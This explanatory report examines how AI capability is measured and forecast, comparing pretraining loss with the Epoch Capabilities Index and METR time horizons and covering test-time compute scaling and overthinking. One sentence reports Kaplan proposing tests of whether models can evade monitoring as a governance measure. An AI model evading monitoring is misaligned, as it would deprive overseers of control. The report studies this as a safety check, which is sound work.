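Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and he supports this with OpenAI's own figures.

The table shows those losses beside two measures of ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the losses and the scores on Anthropic's internal index. The last column gives the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's public scale that combines many benchmarks.

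| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet they differ by 22 points on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores well below o3. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's and added many internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, according to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial reference page on that group. Both indexes rank the four models in the same order. Anthropic's own models show a similar pattern. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

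o1 and o3 are reasoning models. Reinforcement learning taught them to write a long chain of thought before answering, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to it. A measurement of loss cannot register this skill, because the test asks for each next token immediately. Pachocki himself acknowledges that chain of thought does not lower a model's loss, according to overfeed.news.

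Models with public weights allow a cleaner comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its earlier V3, so the two have the same pretraining loss. Epoch AI gives V3 a score of 133.1 and R1 a score of 139.7, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

Still, loss matters a good deal when later training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scored about 10 points higher with a loss only 0.028 lower. (GPT-4.5 came out nine months later, so better later training may explain part of the gain.) Faisal quotes Kaplan's own summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A model that predicts text very well has learned a lot, which developers can usually bring out with ordinary later training, but further training may also make a model that predicts less well highly capable. In Ivanov's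 extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but its abilities have no corresponding limit.

Forecasts based on loss alone would also have predicted very little of the improvement in OpenAI's models since GPT-4. Loss barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, yet the models' scores on Epoch AI's scale rose 27 points, from 126 to 153. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that this progress came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, but GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher 14 months later.

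Kaplan argues that limits on AI development should not rely on loss alone. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also easily evade a cap, because changes in how they train a model or format the test can change the measured loss, as oaoage reports. A cap would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable. He would add an index of a model's ability after all its training, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

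Training compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. That is less than five times the figure *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4, a model from early 2023. Outsiders had assumed much larger training runs, so anyone who fitted Anthropic's scores to public estimates of its compute used the wrong inputs. Recent gains therefore owe less to compute and more to better methods than those estimates implied.

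### How much progress does loss miss?

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when loss does not change. Using the same 19 open reasoning models as in the test of Ord's objection, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted the formula

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

where loss is that of the base model. The coefficient c gives the yearly gain in ability among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, and the result did not depend much on which kind of text Ivanov used to measure loss. Restricting the data to one developer's models could change it more, but 52 percent lay within the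 error bars of every variation that Ivanov tried.

The 6.9 points include everything that improved over time without lowering loss, such as better reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. They exclude the largest single step, from GPT-4o to o1, because every model in the sample was already a reasoning model. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. Developers under a cap would also have a strong reason to move staff and compute to later training, which could raise the yearly gain above 6.9 points.

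A straight-line formula also assumes that equal drops in loss add equal numbers of points. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this in general, comparing loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly. Ivanov's close fit suggests that the assumption is reasonable over the range of those 19 models, but it gives little reason to trust the line at losses no model has reached yet.

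If loss drives even half of progress, the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 should have made measured ability rise faster too. METR found no such acceleration at the corresponding time in either the ECI or its own index. Three of its researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes. They suggested that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between the two has changed over the history of OpenAI's models. Both indices let a model write as much as helps it, so either kind of improvement raises its score.

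Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability rises by 14 points a year. Before 2026, lower loss contributes 2 points and better use of tokens contributes 12. From 2026, lower loss contributes 9 and better use of tokens 5. The loss curve then bends sharply while the ability index stays straight. Gains from better use of tokens would have to slow down just as gains from lower loss sped up, which would be a strange coincidence if the two were independent. It would be less strange if a company had a limited number of researchers and computers and moved them from improving token use to lowering loss.

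METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Anthropic's record fits it loosely. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that Anthropic's loss curve bends less partly because the loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A more direct test would score OpenAI's models on questions they must answer immediately, with no chain of thought. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should have been almost flat until early 2026 and then risen quickly, as the loss figures suggest.

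## Has measured ability risen at a steady rate?

Forecasters mostly track progress in AI with two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. For years the ECI rose by a roughly constant number of points each year, and the time horizon doubled at roughly constant intervals. Around 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, both started to rise about twice as fast. Ability has been predictable for stretches of a year or more, but forecasts that extended the older trends were far too low.

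### How the ECI combines many tests

A single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can compare models only over a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. They fitted one formula to all the scores:

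score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 0.1. On the easier one, model X scores 27 percent and model Y scores 73 percent. The formula puts X 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty and Y 10 points above it, so Y is 20 points ahead of X. On the harder benchmark, Y scores 27 percent and model Z scores 73 percent, so Z is 20 points ahead of Y. Z is therefore 40 points ahead of X, even though X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

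A computer estimates every ability, difficulty and discrimination together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Epoch AI therefore fixed the public scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

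A single number does not show differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Developers can also train models for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges that this may inflate some scores. But the formula does not use release dates or compute figures, so it does not force ability to rise in a straight line over time.

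### How METR measures a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the time horizon because it is hard to tell from benchmark scores what a model can do in practice. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, it was about 50 minutes.

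The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. When models complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

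The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. If METR's human completion times were all twice too long, every horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

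### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year, from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The highest score among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, has risen by about 14 points a year, from 137 for o1-mini to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The time horizon also began to double faster than METR's original estimate of once every seven months. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. The time horizon and the ECI agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every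 four months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether the acceleration was real. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

- one straight line
- two separate straight lines, for reasoning and non-reasoning models
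- a straight line with at most one break
- five curves that can bend upwards, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date

It fitted each curve to the early part of the record and measured how well that curve predicted the following months, with six months as the main test. It then added one more observation and repeated the process.

Progress had clearly accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and the two separate lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the data up to April 2026 don't rule out that progress is still accelerating, which would lead to much higher forecasts than a single change of slope.

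A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, with no such break. Models work on it without outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break might be hard to detect. The other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI cautions that abilities in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

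The overall trend can also hide differences between companies. A November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, separates the ECI record by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not increase this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, and its models then caught up with OpenAI's. Each company sped up once, so the industry's overall pace did not double twice.

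nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup was the same change to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead considers AI's help with research the likely main cause. If nostalgebraist is right, progress will not keep accelerating once every leading company has made the change, unless another improvement of similar size follows.

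### How well did earlier extrapolations do?

The table extends three trends from a model at the start of the period and compares the results with what happened.

| Trend | Starting point | Extrapolation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, 6 points a year | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 142 in June 2026 | 162 |
| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 2.6 hours in February 2026 | About 12 hours |
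| ECI, 13 points a year | GPT-5, August 2025 | 161 in June 2026 | 162 |

For the third trend, Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 ECI points. This trend predicted later results well because its data included a year of reasoning models and the rate of progress didn't shift again. The outcome in the second row is uncertain (METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but even the lower end is twice the extrapolated figure.

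Even a forecaster who knew about the acceleration guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent, faster trend continued. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which meant that more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the year had already happened.

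### Models are outgrowing the tests

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model solves nearly everything, the estimated length depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used in early 2026. That set had 31 long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

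Small choices in the analysis therefore matter more for the strongest models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow. This had raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models and generally lowered the 80 percent horizons of all models.

By November, METR had concluded that models were still improving quickly but had become harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored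 philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have also improved at tasks that are hard to check. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But ratings like these don't give a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

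### Ability has no natural unit

ECI points, unlike metres and seconds, have no meaning independent of particular tests. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can usually tell us which of two models is better but not how much better. If so, we cannot use the data to determine whether ability is accelerating or what the returns to scale are, because answering either question requires a measure on which equal steps mean equal gains.

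The ECI formula itself illustrates the problem. Suppose Epoch AI had reported K = e^(C/10) as a model's ability instead of C, and H = e^(D/10) as a benchmark's difficulty instead of D. With a discrimination of 0.1, the formula becomes

score = K / (K + H)

Both scales predict exactly the same scores, so no test result could favour one over the other. But a model that gains 14 points a year on the first scale becomes four times as able each year on the second. The table shows the progress of such a model, starting from an ECI of 120.

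| Year | ECI | K, compared with year 0 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1 | 12% |
| 1 | 134 | 4 | 35% |
| 2 | 148 | 16 | 69% |
| 3 | 162 | 67 | 90% |
| 4 | 176 | 270 | 97% |

The same progress is linear in the second column and exponential in the third, while in the last it speeds up and then levels off. Epoch AI intends equal ECI gains to be equally impressive, but acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI.

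The time horizon has this problem too, even though its unit is the hour, because it measures human work, and ten times the human time doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a model that improved steadily would seem to speed up as its horizon crossed the easy range. This effect can't explain the rapid growth of 2025 and early 2026, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed 30 minutes.

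Some comparisons do not depend on the unit. GPT-4.5 came out after o1 but scored lower, and it would do so on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Time lags also stay the same when the scale changes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, slightly above the 156.5 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored in March. Moonshot was thus about four months behind on that comparison, though the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line gradually, but it can't create or remove a sudden change of direction like the one in 2024.

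The objection therefore does little to weaken forecasts of specific results, such as a score on a named benchmark or a success rate on day-long programming tasks. It is much more serious for claims that intelligence itself is growing exponentially, or that its growth is slowing, because those claims need some outside measure of what a gain in ability is worth.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

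One outside measure is how often AI systems complete the work that employees give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Naam used horizons at 80 percent success and estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores.

| Benchmark or forecast horizon | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
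|---|---|---|
| Estimated for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimated for the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. He concludes that these forecasts overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

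Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work often depends on earlier conversations, an existing program or someone's judgment. METR had already warned that models do worse on messier tasks, and that horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also times people who are new to a task, so work that counts as two hours on its scale can take an experienced employee much less time.

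Naam records three replies from critics. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. He did convert his benchmark figures from ECI scores, and 26.7 hours is well outside the range METR considers reliable. But an error of 5 ECI points would change a horizon only about twofold, far too little to explain a 33-fold gap. Another is that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain a gap with the best models in the industry, but not the gap in the first row of the table, where the benchmark estimates are for the same models.

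The third reply, that some internal tasks are impossible, could explain much more. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 2 hours on possible tasks, but 15 percent of the tasks employees assign are impossible as stated. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, the model must succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones. On a curve of the kind METR uses, that cuts its 80 percent horizon from 2 hours to 24 minutes. If 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 80 percent. How much this reply explains depends on how many impossible tasks employees assign, which a company could check by having skilled people attempt a sample of the tasks the model failed.

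OpenAI's own results also look quite different at 50 percent success. The internal data come from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

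A METR-style curve drawn through each month's two rates gives only rough estimates of the horizons, because there are just two points per month. The 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates suggest that agents are getting much better at long tasks, but that their reliability on short ones is improving much less. Naam's choice of 80 percent therefore makes a large difference. The 80 percent horizon matters more when failures are serious or hard to notice, while the 50 percent horizon may be enough when someone can quickly check the result and try again.

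Both figures are harder to interpret because the mix of tasks that OpenAI employees delegated changed during the year. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents handle well, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. They may also have given better agents harder work of the same length, which would lower it. Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed about 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running trained models.

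This variation helps make sense of OpenAI's claim, two months earlier, that it had built an automated "research intern" (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can do some tasks that take days and still fail most of the half-day tasks that researchers give it.

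Forecasts depend heavily on whether the gap between benchmarks and internal work is constant or growing. If benchmark horizons double every four months and internal horizons stay 33 times shorter, internal work reaches each horizon about 20 months after the benchmarks do. If internal horizons double half as fast, the delay keeps growing, and the benchmark trend becomes a steadily worse guide to what companies can delegate. Naam's evidence points to a growing gap at 80 percent success, but it covers only June to October 2026.

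## How much does longer thinking improve an AI's answers?

The faster rise in measured ability since 2024 began with reasoning models, which use far more test-time compute than earlier ones. Each doubling of that compute typically adds a similar number of points to a test score until the curve levels off. Some early reasoning models levelled off after about ten thousand tokens on competition mathematics. The newest can keep improving through tens of millions of tokens on tasks where they can check their own progress, but they gain much less on other tasks, such as reading pictures.

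### How a reasoning model uses test-time compute

A language model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, about two operations per parameter. A model with 32 billion parameters uses about 64 billion operations per token, so if it has to answer immediately, it spends about as much computation on a competition problem as on 2 + 2.

A chain of thought removes this limit. The model writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the text it reads when it produces the next token. It can then build on that result, check it, or drop it and try another method. With a chain of 16,000 tokens, the same model can use about 10^15 operations.

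OpenAI introduced the approach to the public with o1 in September 2024. The announcement included a chart of o1's scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against test-time compute on a logarithmic axis. The scores rose as compute increased. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces the chart.

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, a computer checks its answers, and training makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely. DeepSeek published its version of this method in 2025. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained one of its models, R1-Zero, this way directly from a base model. R1-Zero began to reflect and check its work in its answers, but the answers were also harder to read and mixed several languages.

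### Equal gains, then a plateau

METR (2026) observes in a July note on ways to score AI agents that returns to test-time compute are roughly logarithmic in many experiments. Scores on some tasks follow a power law instead, and on others there may be no consistent relationship.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured how accuracy changed with the length of thinking in two open models with 32 billion parameters, a version of DeepSeek's R1 and a model called s1. They set thinking budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the budget, they made it answer. The table shows accuracy on 60 AIME problems.

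| Thinking budget, in tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Each doubling of thinking length, up to 8,000 tokens, added about 5 to 9 points to R1-32B's score. The final doubling added only 1 point to its score and slightly lowered s1-32B's. The gain per token fell much faster than the gain per doubling. An extra 500 tokens added about 3 points to R1-32B's score at the start, but only a quarter of a point between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens.

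Commercial models also show large gains followed by small ones. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models at several thinking levels, from low to extra-high. Its benchmark, the Grounded Integration Measure, has 820 new problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. One problem asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963, so the letter is probably not genuine.

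Patel and colleagues estimated each model's ability, in logits, at each thinking level, using a formula much like the one behind the ECI. On a problem with a discrimination of 1, a gain of 0.9 logits would raise an expected score from 50 to 71 percent. Six models gained between 0.62 and 0.92 logits from low to high effort, about the difference between two leading models. But GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits from high to extra-high effort, which is well within the margin of error and would raise its expected score on the same problem from 50 to 50.3 percent.

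Even the strongest model got full marks on only about 39 percent of the problems, so GPT-5.4 Pro still had room to improve when its scores leveled off. However, each company decides how much thinking "high" means, so the results show that returns diminish from one setting to the next, but not how many points a tenfold increase in tokens would add.

The gains also depended on the kind of problem. From low to medium effort, performance improved most on spatial and intuitive problems, by 0.42 logits on average. From medium to high effort, it improved by only about 0.13 on those problems, compared with 0.26 on logical reasoning. The benefit of more thinking seems to level off earlier for some kinds of problem than for others.

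### When longer thinking loses right answers

A model overthinks when it reaches the right answer and then abandons it. To look for this, Zhou and colleagues recorded each model's answer every 500 tokens. They report that from about 7,000 tokens onwards, R1-32B lost more right answers than it gained.

That threshold is doubtful because the counts behind it are inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues say each count runs from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, the number of lost answers grows from 31 when counting starts at 1,000 tokens to 83 when it starts at 16,000, where it should be zero. This error is also a reason to trust the accuracy figures less. The overall pattern in those figures is more credible, because several earlier experiments also found that accuracy can fall when chains of thought become too long.

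Zhou and colleagues also read 80 of the lost answers. In 54 of them, R1-32B had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it had tried a different method and made a mistake. On a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, accuracy started to fall sooner on easier problems, peaking at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and about 7,500 for the hardest.

Forcing a model to continue might cause some of these errors, so Zhou and colleagues also examined 312 cases in which R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Its accuracy was 52 percent for chains of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47 percent for chains of 12,000 to 16,000. This comparison can't show that length causes mistakes, because models write more on harder problems, as Patel and colleagues found on GIM, and would get more of those wrong anyway.

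*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides better evidence. The researchers let models submit many answers to the same task and normally counted the best one. They then rescored the runs in which models got no feedback, counting only the first or the last answer. Scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. A model can run the software to check whether a repair works, but it has no such test for a medical reply. Overthinking is therefore a real problem, but it seems to depend on whether the model can recognise a right answer.

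### Long problems and *The Illusion of Thinking*

Some problems need a long chain of thought because they have many steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly success falls as problems get longer. It tested five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. The four tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, finding an item in a list, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. Problems had 2 to 500 items, and each model attempted 100 problems of each size.

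The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the relationship is approximately

chance of success = e^(−n/ν)

where n is the number of items and ν measures the model's ability. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. The formula gives the smallest model about a 2 percent chance of adding 100 numbers correctly and the largest about 76 percent. The same curve would result if each extra number carried a fixed risk of a fatal slip, of about 3.7 percent for the smallest model and 0.3 percent for the largest.

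Larger models could solve longer problems, but the length they could handle grew more slowly than model size. Doubling the parameter count multiplied ν by about 1.61, so a model needed about 2.7 times as many parameters to handle problems twice as long. Larger models' correct answers took about as many tokens as those of smaller models, perhaps because adding 100 numbers takes about 100 steps regardless of model size.

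These results come from mechanical tasks and fairly weak models from early 2025. A model that can run code would write a one-line program for any of the four tasks. But exponential decay matters wherever a model must carry out many dependent steps without checking them, and it helps explain a well-known dispute about reasoning models.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could adjust, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind could solve the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, reasoning models also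 began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The Apple team concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

A small, constant error rate would also produce such a collapse. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
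| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He added that writing out every move of a large Hanoi puzzle could exceed a model's output limit, and that models could write a correct program to solve one. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with only solvable river crossings, and models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But the models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks, which supports part of Apple's finding.

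By the end of 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had built a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Several short runs of a small model voted on each move. The Apple experiment had identified a real weakness in long, unchecked procedures, but checking each step largely removed it.

### Mistakes that more thinking rarely fixes

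AI models have helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, yet they can still fail at simple tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 text and picture questions that people find easy and tested 18 models on them. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when a question counted only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

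Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because the model can only reason about what it has taken from the picture. If it sees five mugs where there are six, more careful reasoning will not reveal the sixth. Similarly, in GIM, extra thinking helped more on text-only problems than on those with pictures or documents.

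When a question is about an image, looking at the image again might help more than thinking longer, but the evidence is mixed. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models tools for inspecting scientific images, such as enlarging part of an image, and tested them on 161 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 59 percent, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. This compares two models, so Claude might still have done worse with fewer inspections. But models often answered incorrectly even after extensive inspection.

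On GIM, extra thinking also helped relatively little with problems that depend on knowledge. A model that has never learned a fact usually can't work it out, although it may be able to look it up.

### Newer models keep improving for longer

The strongest argument against an early plateau is that it was a feature of the first generation of reasoning models. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models by whether they keep improving when they think for longer than they ever did in training. If a model was trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, it might stop improving at that length, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or even a billion. Tillman calls improvement beyond the training length compute extrapolation. He argues that o1 and R1 lacked it, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

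To measure it, Tillman defines N as the amount of compute per task below which 99 percent of the training compute was spent. He uses 99 percent rather than the longest single task because a model learns little from one unusually long example. He then defines two quantities:

- The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which more compute stops helping. If performance rises until the model uses 20 times N, the ceiling is 20.
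- The *slope* compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier curve would have predicted. If f is the curve fitted to results below N, and C is a larger amount of compute, the slope is the number p for which performance at C equals f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)].

Suppose a model scores 60 points at N and had been gaining 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The earlier curve predicts 80 points at 100 times N. If the model scores 70, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope is 0.5. If it then stops improving, its ceiling is 100 times N.

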